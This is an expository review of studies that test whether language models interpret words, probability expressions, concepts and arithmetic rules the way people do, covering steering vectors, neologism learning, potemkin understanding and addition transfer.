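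Two phrases have similar effects if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For Llama 3 8B, Jones and colleagues counted two phrases as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.98 (an angle of at most about 11 degrees) and as dissimilar if it was below −0.5 (more than 120 degrees). For Mistral 7B, the thresholds were 0.93 and −0.1. They chose the most extreme thresholds that still left some pairs, so "similar" doesn't mean quite the same for both models. The vectors for words about length and emotion mostly looked sensible, but for Llama 3, "cynical" was closer to "investigative" than to "negative".

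Ten annotators produced the human thesaurus. There were 27,084 possible pairs, so the researchers asked only about the 1,260 that the models' thesauruses had marked as similar or dissimilar. Three annotators judged each pair, answering questions such as whether it would be expected or unexpected for prose to become more existential when edited to be clearer. A pair counted only if all three agreed. The researchers also tried a cheaper version in which OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted what people would expect.

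There are two kinds of clash. In an unexpected side effect, two phrases affect the model similarly although people think they shouldn't. In an inadequate update, people expect a text that fits one phrase to fit the other too (a "thorough" text should be "detailed"), but the model's vectors for the two phrases point in different directions.

A clash is only a prediction, so Jones and colleagues tested about 30 from each list. For each clash, they generated 100 pairs of texts, one with the phrase in the prompt and one without, and GPT-4 judged which text in each pair was, for instance, more insulting. The success rate is the share of text pairs in which the predicted effect appeared. For comparison, they also tested phrase pairs that people or GPT-4 had called unexpected, without using the model's vectors to select them.

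The table shows how many of the predicted side effects had a success rate of at least 90%. In "editing", the model revised its own answers to ethical questions, and in "steering", it wrote articles, memos and similar texts in a requested style.

| Task | Who judged what is expected | Llama 3: TED | Llama 3: comparison | Mistral: TED | Mistral: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | GPT-4 | 23% | 0% | 31% | 12% |
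| Editing | annotators | 57% | 7% | 23% | 13% |
| Steering | GPT-4 | 40% | 7% | 52% | 9% |
| Steering | annotators | 57% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

(The paper's introduction attributes the 23% and 0% figures to steering, but its detailed results show that they are for editing.) The vectors help to find side effects, since the proportion is higher than in the comparison in every row. They are less useful for inadequate updates, where hardly any predictions reached 90%. Some predictions of side effects were also completely wrong. For example, Llama 3's vectors for "playful" and "negative" were similar, but its playful texts were more negative than the plain ones in only 18 of 100 pairs.

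In the most striking example, the judge rated Llama 3's "enthusiastic" texts more dishonest than its plain ones in 97 of 100 pairs. One enthusiastic article said that the James Webb Space Telescope had detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars and that this might be a sign of life. The judge only had to say which of two texts was more dishonest, so the result doesn't show how many articles contained a falsehood. The prompts also asked for "maximally" enthusiastic text, which invites exaggeration.

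GPT-4, which served as the judge, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 84% of 200 pairs of texts. Individual annotators agreed with the majority on 91%, so using GPT-4 as the judge isn't a serious weakness. If anything, GPT-4 was too strict, since it confirmed the predicted effect in 86% of these pairs and the annotators confirmed it in 97%.

The definition of "unexpected" is a bigger problem. Annotators had to mark a change as unexpected if it made the text worse, for example by making it insulting. An annotator who knew that witty people are often a little rude would still have had to mark rudeness as unexpected. Both models' witty texts were more disrespectful than their plain ones in 98% of pairs, which may be undesirable, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models use "witty" differently from people.

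A fair test would have people write plain and enthusiastic articles on the same subjects, and have the same judge compare them for honesty. Human advertising copy exaggerates too, so the judge would probably also rate people's enthusiastic articles as less honest than their plain ones. If it did so in 95 pairs out of 100, Llama 3's use of "enthusiastic" would be quite normal in this respect. A large gap between the human and Llama 3 results, or a much higher rate of invented facts in Llama 3's articles, would be good evidence of a deviation.

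The two models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have published a replication on newer models. Computing the vectors requires access to a model's weights, which companies don't release for most leading chatbots. But anyone can run the final check on any chatbot, so a tester could take the pairs that TED found in open models and try them on current chatbots.

### Teaching a model a new word

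TED works from a list of phrases drawn up in advance, and nobody would have thought to include "lack". In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found the word's odd effect by asking Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, for synonyms.

The researchers added a new token to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding copied from a neutral word such as "accurate". They then trained the model on questions followed by "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new token, and paired each question with a one-sentence answer. Training changed only the new embedding. Afterwards, the new token reliably produced very short answers. Since the rest of the network was unchanged, the new embedding must work through connections that the model already had.

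The researchers then prompted the model to list ten synonyms for the new word, a method they call self-verbalization. Gemma's output wrongly described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the synonyms included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

A model's account of a word may be invented, so the researchers checked it with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new token with the proposed synonym and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. When "Give me a lack answer" followed the question, the mean length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a lack answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, it listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, then wrote "Repeat."

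The effect also appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never encountered the new token. Its median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that "lack" is a machine-only synonym for brevity.

"Lack" came from an informal experiment, and the synonyms in the systematic one were usually much less effective. Hewitt's team trained new words for seven kinds of answer, including long, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. They scored each request by how much of the gap it closed between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples:

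$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score with the request}-\text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples}-\text{ordinary score}}$$

The training examples for short answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2), or 65%, of the gap. Averaged over the seven kinds, the new words closed 92% of the gap, but the first synonym the model offered closed only 25%. Without "statement", which closed 86% of the gap for one-sentence answers, the average for first synonyms falls to 15%. Picking the most effective synonym after testing them all raised the average over all seven kinds to 39%, though some of that gain is presumably luck.

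"Detailed" was a synonym for the new word meaning "long", but asking for a "detailed" answer made answers slightly shorter (733 words, down from 778). Gemma's default answers may already be about as detailed as it makes them. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made answers noticeably more flattering, closing 25% of the gap, and asking for a "tiny" one made them wrong more often (24%).

Longer descriptions were much more effective. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word, had Gemini turn the replies into an instruction, and tested that instruction in place of the word. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average. For the word that made answers overuse "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini copied the habit from Gemma's replies rather than basing the instruction on Gemma's description.

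Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) ran a small follow-up on Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They trained one new word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren, which closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap respectively. The model gave ordinary synonyms, such as "brief" and "succinct" for the first word and "childlike" for the second. It also coined "poornessily", which it explained as making things easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect this was a failed attempt to write the new token itself. They didn't test "lack", so the evidence for it still comes from two models made by the same company.

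### Whether "lack" has a deviant meaning

"Give me a lack answer" isn't grammatical English, so anyone who takes it seriously has to guess what it means. An answer that lacks something has parts left out, so a short answer is a sensible guess, even though people don't normally use "lack" to ask for one. If most people would make the same guess, Gemma hasn't learned a strange meaning for "lack".

A simpler possibility is that any puzzling instruction makes the model write less. The synonyms that Gemma suggested for one-sentence answers in the systematic experiment provide a partial check:

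| Word in "Give me a … answer" | Mean sentences | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| (no such request) | 42.9 | 0% |
| record | 42.8 | 0% |
| citation | 37.1 | 14% |
| verbatim | 29.3 | 33% |
| text | 17.7 | 60% |
| lack | 15.8 | 65% |
| assertion | 13.1 | 71% |
| statement | 7.0 | 86% |

Asking for a "record answer" had no effect, though it is about as odd as asking for a "lack answer", so oddness alone doesn't explain the result. The words with the largest effects, "statement" and "assertion", are the easiest to understand, because people often make a statement or assertion in one sentence. "Lack" fits this pattern fairly well. On the present evidence, the model seems more likely to be interpreting an odd request reasonably than to be giving the word a deviant meaning.

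An experiment with people could settle the matter. It would randomly assign several hundred people to instructions that differ in one word: "lack", "record", "brief" or one of a few other nouns that are equally odd in that position. Each person would see a question, the instruction and three answers of very different lengths, and would choose the answer that best fits the request or say that the request makes no sense. Asking people to write the answers themselves would work less well, since few would write 43 sentences about tiramisu under any instruction.

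If most people chose the shortest answer for "lack" but not for "record", they would share the model's reading. If they treated "lack" just like "record", the model would have a link between "lack" and short answers that people don't have. With 200 people per word, the margin of error on each percentage would be at most about 7 points, small enough to detect an effect anywhere near as large as Gemma's.

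Testing the model on ordinary sentences would also be useful. "Explain the lack of rain in the Atacama Desert" and "Explain the shortage of rain in the Atacama Desert" should produce answers of about the same length. If they do, the odd effect is limited to one garbled kind of request. If "lack" shortens the answer even here, the deviation would affect normal use, and a charitable reading of the request could not explain it.

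### Words for probability

Words such as "likely" and "possible" are easier to compare, because researchers have asked people for decades what numbers these words stand for. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 such expressions, and repeated each question ten times. They compared the replies with a benchmark that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

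The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models generally gave somewhat higher numbers than people did. The gap seemed about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for this was weak, and the difference disappeared when the models also had to explain their answers.

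The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. But some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean nearly 50%, so the human average is misleading and few people would say 37%. The models' average is close to the second group's answer. To show a deviation, testers would have to compare the whole spread of answers and check whether models give the low reading less often than people do.

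Models also differ from people in how they interpret opposites. If "likely" means 80%, "unlikely" might be expected to mean 20%, so that the two add up to 100%. In the human benchmark, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, and "probable" and "improbable" to 84%. The models' totals are about 96% and 91%. Models therefore come closer than people to treating these words as exact complements, although individual models vary a lot.

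Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a random number, asked for a matching word, and in a separate conversation asked what number that word stood for. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. Asking whether a word's meaning is standard makes little sense for those few, because they have no stable number for the word.

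The probability a model gives when asked what "likely" means may not match how it uses the word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested use by prompting models to include expressions of uncertainty in their answers to mathematics, science and medical questions, then checking which answers were right. For comparison, they compiled the probabilities that people assign to 115 expressions, based on an average of 336 ratings per expression.

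If the models used these expressions as people understand them, answers with more doubtful wording should be wrong more often. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the human table separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing. In the eighth, OpenAI's GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, it did worse than guessing.

Duan and colleagues then worked out new values for each model, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether its answers were right. To see what such a number means, suppose that every answer contains one expression, and that $k$ of the $n$ answers containing "possible" are right. The fitting procedure looks for the value $c$ that minimises

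$$-k\log c-(n-k)\log(1-c)$$

and the minimum is at $c=k/n$, which is simply the share of those answers that are right. They report that "possible" often goes with much less uncertainty in a model than it does for people.

This agrees in direction with the result of 51 against 37, but it isn't clear evidence of a different meaning. A model that gets 95% of school mathematics problems right will be right most of the time even when it writes "possible". It might use the word just as people do but underestimate its own accuracy at mathematics. The human figures also measure what readers take the word to mean, rather than how often people who write "possible" are right. A matching human baseline would come from people answering the same questions with the same list of expressions.

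The method is also poorly suited to finding deviations in rare expressions. To get stable values for phrases such as "faint chance", Duan's team pulled the values of expressions with similar meanings towards each other. If a model used a rare phrase in a strange way, this adjustment could make the phrase's value look normal.

A more direct test of operational semantics would put the word in a prompt that calls for a decision. The tester could tell a model that rain is "likely" on the day of an outdoor wedding and ask whether to hire a tent, then repeat the question with probabilities from 10% to 90%. The percentage that leads to the same advice as "likely" is what the word means in practice, and people could do the same task. The tester would have to vary the context, because earlier work cited by Petridis and colleagues found that models gave the same expression a higher number when they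 judged the statement it described to be true. People do this too, but the effect was much larger in models.

### Unusual vocabulary in reasoning text

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and some of this text is hard for people to follow. A likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer automatically, and this check doesn't require the reasoning to be in ordinary English.

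*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) states this as a theorem. Two models that are equally likely to reach the right answers earn the same reward, however strange one model's reasoning text is, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't limit how far the text can drift from human language. Training on written solutions limits the drift because the model has to imitate a fixed body of text. The theorem is another case of underdetermination, and like the others it shows only that drift is possible.

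They also prove that capping the drift caps the reward. By their measure, a model that becomes completely certain of the right answer has moved infinitely far from human text, even if its reasoning is in perfect English, so the proof doesn't show that good reasoning requires odd language.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning in some runs and written solutions in others, with five random seeds for each model and method. They cut the models' reasoning texts off at various points and had three other models guess the final answer from what remained, without seeing the question. They treated more accurate guesses as a sign of more legible text.

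Llama and Gemma wrote less legible text after reinforcement learning than after training on written solutions, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller suggest that a model's language drifts when it has to discover a new way of solving problems. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing after giving its answer. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

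The researchers also tested runs on text generated by runs with different seeds. Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning interpreted one another's text less well than runs trained on written solutions did, which suggests that each run's use of language had changed in a different way. If so, such unusual vocabulary may not reappear after retraining with a new seed, unlike habits that many models share, such as using the name "Elara".

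The experiment measured legibility, not vocabulary or meaning. A text can be hard to follow because it skips steps or puts them in a strange order, even if every word is used normally. The written solutions may also have been easier for the other models to read because those models had seen many like them. In one example, a Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what the model's words refer to, but an ordinary reasoning error would look the same.

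Evidence about large models is mostly anecdotal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found passages in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 that make no sense to a human reader. Users complain about the jargon of Anthropic's Claude models, such as "owner-gated" for something that only owners can do, and someone has built a tool that translates it into plain English. Sullivan and Koller cite no count of how often such words occur and no test of what they mean to the models.

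Jose found in 2025 that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning made the answers considerably worse. The passages therefore seem to contribute to the answers, but the finding doesn't show what any particular word in them means. Plug-in evaluation could help find out. A tester would replace an odd word in a reasoning text with a proposed plain-English equivalent, let the model continue, and compare its answers with those it gives after the original word and after an unrelated one. If the answers stay the same with the plain equivalent but change with the unrelated word, the translation has probably captured what the odd word does. If the answers also stay the same with the unrelated word, the odd word contributed nothing to that passage that needs translating.

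## Testing how a concept or rule is applied to new cases

A test that only asks a model to explain a concept can miss a failure to apply it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked about them, it correctly answered that they didn't. A person who can explain the scheme can usually write four lines that follow it. The paper calls failures of this kind potemkin understanding.

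### Why exams work for people

An exam covers a tiny part of what a student could be asked, yet teachers infer from it how the student would do on the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku.

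To make the argument precise, they let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all texts relevant to a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that gives 1 for texts that are valid and 0 for texts that aren't, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that people hold, including their misreadings, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ contains every interpretation that a language model could have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of test items that only people with the correct interpretation get entirely right:

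$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A model has potemkin understanding if its own interpretation passes this test and is still wrong somewhere:

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S, \quad\text{but}\quad f\neq f^*$$

Suppose people hold only three views about haikus: that the lines must have 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct view here), that they must have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three-line poem counts. A single question is then a keystone set. If people are asked whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku, only those with the correct view will say no. But a model might follow the rule "5, 7 and 5 syllables, unless the poem mentions a city". It would answer that question correctly and later wrongly reject a haiku about Paris.

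One question rules out very few rival rules. It is enough for people only because nobody holds the rules it fails to rule out. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$. The test also works under the weaker condition that every interpretation a model could have is one that some people have. There is little reason to expect a network whose inductive bias differs from ours to meet even this condition.

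### How often models misapply concepts they can define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from three domains: literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Each model first defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples as genuine or not, writing examples that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

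The published rates for classification are twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would score 1. This table gives the percentage of wrong answers instead. The last column is from a separate test, in which a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then classified it in a new conversation.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Contradicting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
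| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Defining a concept correctly may be too easy a test of understanding. The researchers therefore also required a model to classify several examples correctly to pass, then gave it ten new ones. Performance on the new examples was only modestly better with this extra requirement.

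*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions too, and that the paper cannot show that a keystone set is sufficient even for people. It also criticises the doubling of failure rates, but it halves the rates for all three tasks when only the classification rates had been doubled. The models did fail about 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

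The post's most serious complaint is that there is no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that their tasks are too hard with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples show that some of the failures are strange, but not how many. The lack of a baseline matters most for the psychological biases, where the models had to classify 40 responses from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts had labelled the responses, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with those labels. The post's guess is that people would be wrong less than 20–30% of the time. That seems likely for rhymes, but a few dozen volunteers who had defined the concepts correctly would be enough to check.

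People's mistakes may also be less orderly than the argument requires. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led both people and models to make mistakes, often on the same problems. So people who solve one version can't always solve another that seems to need the same knowledge. This weakens the inference from exams for people as well, although the study tested reasoning about everyday situations, not defined concepts.

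The formal definition also fits some of the tasks badly. An interpretation $f$ classifies texts as valid or invalid, so failing to write a valid text doesn't show that $f$ is wrong. GPT-4o correctly answered that its own lines didn't rhyme, but it failed to write to a plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares potemkin understanding to a gap between knowing and doing, which describes this case better. Of the three tasks, classification is the most relevant for detecting a nonstandard concept.

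All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Related tests on newer models suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge individual answers with how well they list all the acceptable ones. A model might accept 0.5, 1/2 and 50% when shown them, but leave one out of its own list. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1's two scores differed by only 0.04 on numerical tasks but by 0.26 on algorithmic ones. Claude Opus 4.8's scores differed by 0.14 on numerical tasks and 0.08 on algorithmic ones. Both models had a large gap on computer code.

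Definitions are a weak keystone for newer models too. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found 69 subtly falsified definitions that every model tested accepted, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. One defined "conversational" as describing a mode of operation "in which the interaction resembles a human dialog", but omitted that the interaction is between the user and the system. Many people would probably accept that definition too. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. The paper suggests that models with more background knowledge fill in what is missing, much as a knowledgeable reader would.

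### Wrong in the same way, or just inconsistent

A model that misapplies a concept has a deviation only if it does so consistently, which the self-contradiction test was designed to check.

GPT-4o disagreed with its own examples 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of its mistakes therefore probably don't follow any fixed rule. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted itself only 2% of the time but still misclassified 24% of the examples. We would expect this pattern from a model with a stable nonstandard concept, so it would be worth checking whether R1's mistakes have a common feature.

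However, a model could also get a low self-contradiction score by writing only obvious examples. If R1 always wrote perfect rhymes and plain non-rhymes, it would classify them correctly even if it treated slant rhymes differently from people. A better test would have the model classify the same borderline examples several times, with different wording each time.

Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test that needs no human labels. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they had it write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers and grade those. On average, the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. They doubled this rate to get 0.62, which they call a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

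It is a lower bound because a disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, while some mistakes shared by both go unnoticed. But it counts mistakes of any kind, not only misunderstandings. In one example, a model correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. People who understand what a cousin is can make the same kind of mistake with distant relatives.

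### Applying a formula to new numbers

There are no disputes about labels when the correct way to apply a rule to new cases is known. Barman and colleagues took 214 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and paired each with a new problem that has the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one original problem, Janet collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the matching new problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, reserves 89 for testing, uses 53 for calibration and sells the rest for $17 each.

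The researchers gave the model the egg problem and asked for a general formula, which should be $(a-b-c)d$. They then gave the model its own formula with the numbers from the laboratory problem, for which the right answer was $(347-89-53)\times 17=3{,}485$. They called success at this step "transfer" and compared it with success at solving the laboratory problem directly.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the problems directly, so an ordinary test would have rated them almost equal. But they transferred their own formulas correctly in only 86.9% and 72.0% of cases. When the researchers made the largest number in each problem 13 digits long, these rates fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama 3.1 70B's transfer rate fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still produced the right formula more than 85% of the time.

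The fall in accuracy with larger numbers is weak evidence about whether the models can apply a formula, because Qwen3-32B had trouble with 13-digit arithmetic however it approached the problem. It got 36.4% of the 13-digit problems right when it solved them directly, worse than with its formula, and 45.3% when it had the same list of which number belongs to which variable but no formula. The researchers also required exact answers and switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode.

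The gap with ordinary numbers is better evidence, but a model can fail at transfer either because its formula was wrong or because it miscalculated. When Qwen3-32B had the right formula, it got the right answer in 181 of 191 cases, so it seems to have had little difficulty applying a formula to numbers it could handle.

### Following a supplied procedure

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues used the prompt to tell the models exactly how to add with a recursive procedure, which is applied repeatedly to its own output. At each step, it adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, and removes the last digit from each number. The models had to write out every step and then the sum.

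Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82 to none. But Qwen3-32B's written steps were also correct in only 24 of the 90 5-digit sums it got right.

Across all lengths, Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carries were right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had written the same carry every time. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote zeros for every digit of the running answer, ended with steps that would give 100,000, and then stated the correct sum, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own steps.

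Qwen3-32B must therefore have computed most of its sums in some other way. This is good evidence that a correct answer doesn't show which procedure produced it, but not evidence of a nonstandard rule for addition, because the sums were right. For 35-digit numbers, the model did better with the supplied procedure (39%) than when asked for the answer alone (26%) or for an ordinary step-by-step calculation (14%). It is unclear why steps that it mostly got wrong would help.

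Yes-or-no answers can reveal even less about whether a model applied a rule correctly. The researchers gave models 500 geometry problems, each with an explicit criterion to apply, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line. OLMo 2 32B answered correctly in 57.4% of cases, but gave both a correct answer and a sound derivation in only 17.6%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 62.0% and 61.6%.

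Stronger reasoning models have followed instructions of this kind much more closely. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) prescribed procedures for solving logic problems. When the procedure was to work upwards from the given facts, the steps that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave followed it in at least 99% of their correct answers. However, o3 completed only 123 problems this way and Gemini 278, so the figure for o3 may leave out the hardest ones. These problems also differ too much from 35-digit sums for a direct comparison.

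### What a collapse on long inputs shows

Barman and colleagues interpret falling accuracy on longer inputs as a failure to acquire the rule. But a person who adds 35-digit numbers in their head will also make mistakes, and nobody would conclude that they mean something else by "plus". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to studies that conclude that models cannot think because they fail on scaled-up puzzles. It argues that such capacities come in degrees, in people as well as in models.

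One way to check whether a model's wrong answers come from misunderstanding a rule is to keep the rule and the numbers the same and make the work easier. Barman and colleagues did this in a test of composed functions, where the model had to carry out up to five listed operations on small numbers. Llama 3.1 8B got 27.5% right when it had to give only the final answer, and 97.2% when the same numbered instructions came with a request to write down intermediate results. Most of its failures in the first condition were clearly not due to misunderstanding the instructions.

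Model size doesn't remove this limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that even Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, couldn't reliably chain more than six simple steps when it had to answer directly. Models could chain many more when they wrote out their reasoning.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven versions of commercial and open models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 pairs for each length. For every model that didn't run code, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. One common mistake was the close carry error, in which a model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

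These errors looked mostly like independent accidents. If a sum has $n$ columns that add up to 9 or 10, and the model gets each one wrong with probability $p$, it gets the whole sum right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

About 19% of the columns in random sums add up to 9 or 10, so average accuracy on random $d$-digit sums is about $(1-0.19p)^d$. With $p=5\%$, a model would get 95% of 5-digit sums right, 83% of 20-digit sums and 38% of 100-digit sums. This model follows the ordinary rule at every length, and its accuracy falls only because longer sums have more places to make an error. A model that dropped every carry after the tenth digit would be perfect up to ten digits and get almost no 20-digit sums right.

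Bie and colleagues also found a more systematic mistake, in which a model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were of this kind, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits long numbers into three-digit tokens. If the digits don't divide evenly, the last token is shorter, which probably makes the columns harder to line up. In these mistakes, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, while Google's models usually shifted it by one.

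These errors are closer to a deviation than the carry errors are, because a feature of the input predicts when GPT-5 fails. They still look more like misreading the numbers than adding them by a different rule. Together, shifts and close carries account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

The collapse in the small models that Barman and colleagues trained on addition themselves looks very different. They knew the longest numbers that each model had seen, and tested it on slightly longer ones:

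| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Independent slips can't explain a fall from 94.4% to 0.1%, because at the rate of slips suggested by Llama's results on familiar sums, it should have got roughly 90% of the slightly longer ones right. The model's method must depend in some way on the length of the numbers. For example, it might stop writing after a certain number of digits, or it might never have learned to line up columns that far to the left. Marking digit positions improves the results, which suggests that aligning columns is part of the problem. We would need to see the models'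 exact answers to tell whether any of them follows a definite rival rule.

A gradual decline in accuracy suggests that the model has limited ability to carry out the rule, while a sudden decline at the edge of the training range suggests that its rule or method is tied to that range. The distinction isn't perfect, because a model that runs out of space for its answer at a certain length could also show a sudden decline.

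### Models that can run code

A tool for running code can do almost all of the execution for a model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had one, it usually solved long sums with a short Python program and avoided most of the decline in accuracy. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

Barman and colleagues accept that tools may extend the range of correct answers, but regard them as structure added from outside. That is fair if the question is what the network can compute by itself, but a program the model writes is better evidence of how it interprets "plus" than a long sum it does without tools. If the model writes `a + b`, the program specifies ordinary addition and the computer carries it out. If a model with a code tool still gives nonstandard answers, the tester can read the program to check whether it contains the mistake.

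The models tested in *AI-rithmetic* all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may add much longer numbers correctly without tools. The test would be easy to repeat, because anyone can generate new sums and check the answers by computer.

### Choosing the test cases

Random test cases are good for estimating how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, but they are a poor way to find out whether it has learned a different rule. Suppose a model is asked whether at least half of 50 apples are large. If it takes "at least half" to mean "more than half", it answers wrongly only when exactly 25 are large. If a tester picks the number of large apples at random from 0 to 50 for each of 20 test cases, there is a 67% chance that none of the cases has exactly 25.

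*GQG* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) avoids this by using every number from 0 to 50. It combines these with 15 expressions such as "at least half", 12 kinds of object and two questions per combination, which gives 18,360 prompts whose answers a program can compute. The small models tested mostly did no better than guessing, so they are of historical interest only, but the design is still useful. A tester can change the noun while keeping the number and expression fixed, and see whether a model applies "at least half" the same way to penguins as to tables.

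Changing one property at a time matters because sources of difficulty tend to occur together. Longer numbers, for example, contain more carries, take up more tokens and appear less often in training text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a program that generates algebra problems and raises one of nine dimensions of difficulty at a time. To vary the size of numbers, it uses multiplications with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 15 digits. The program can produce new problems on demand, so a model can't have memorised them.

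*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) distinguishes representing a number correctly from carrying out a procedure on it. A tester can separate the two by asking which of two long numbers is larger before asking for their sum. If the model can't compare the numbers, its problem comes before addition. Another test is to write the same value as 0.5, 1/2 and 50%.

The correct answers should also be equally probable as text across test cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was the same. A tester who used ordinary sentences for short messages and random words for long ones could mistake this effect for a problem with length.

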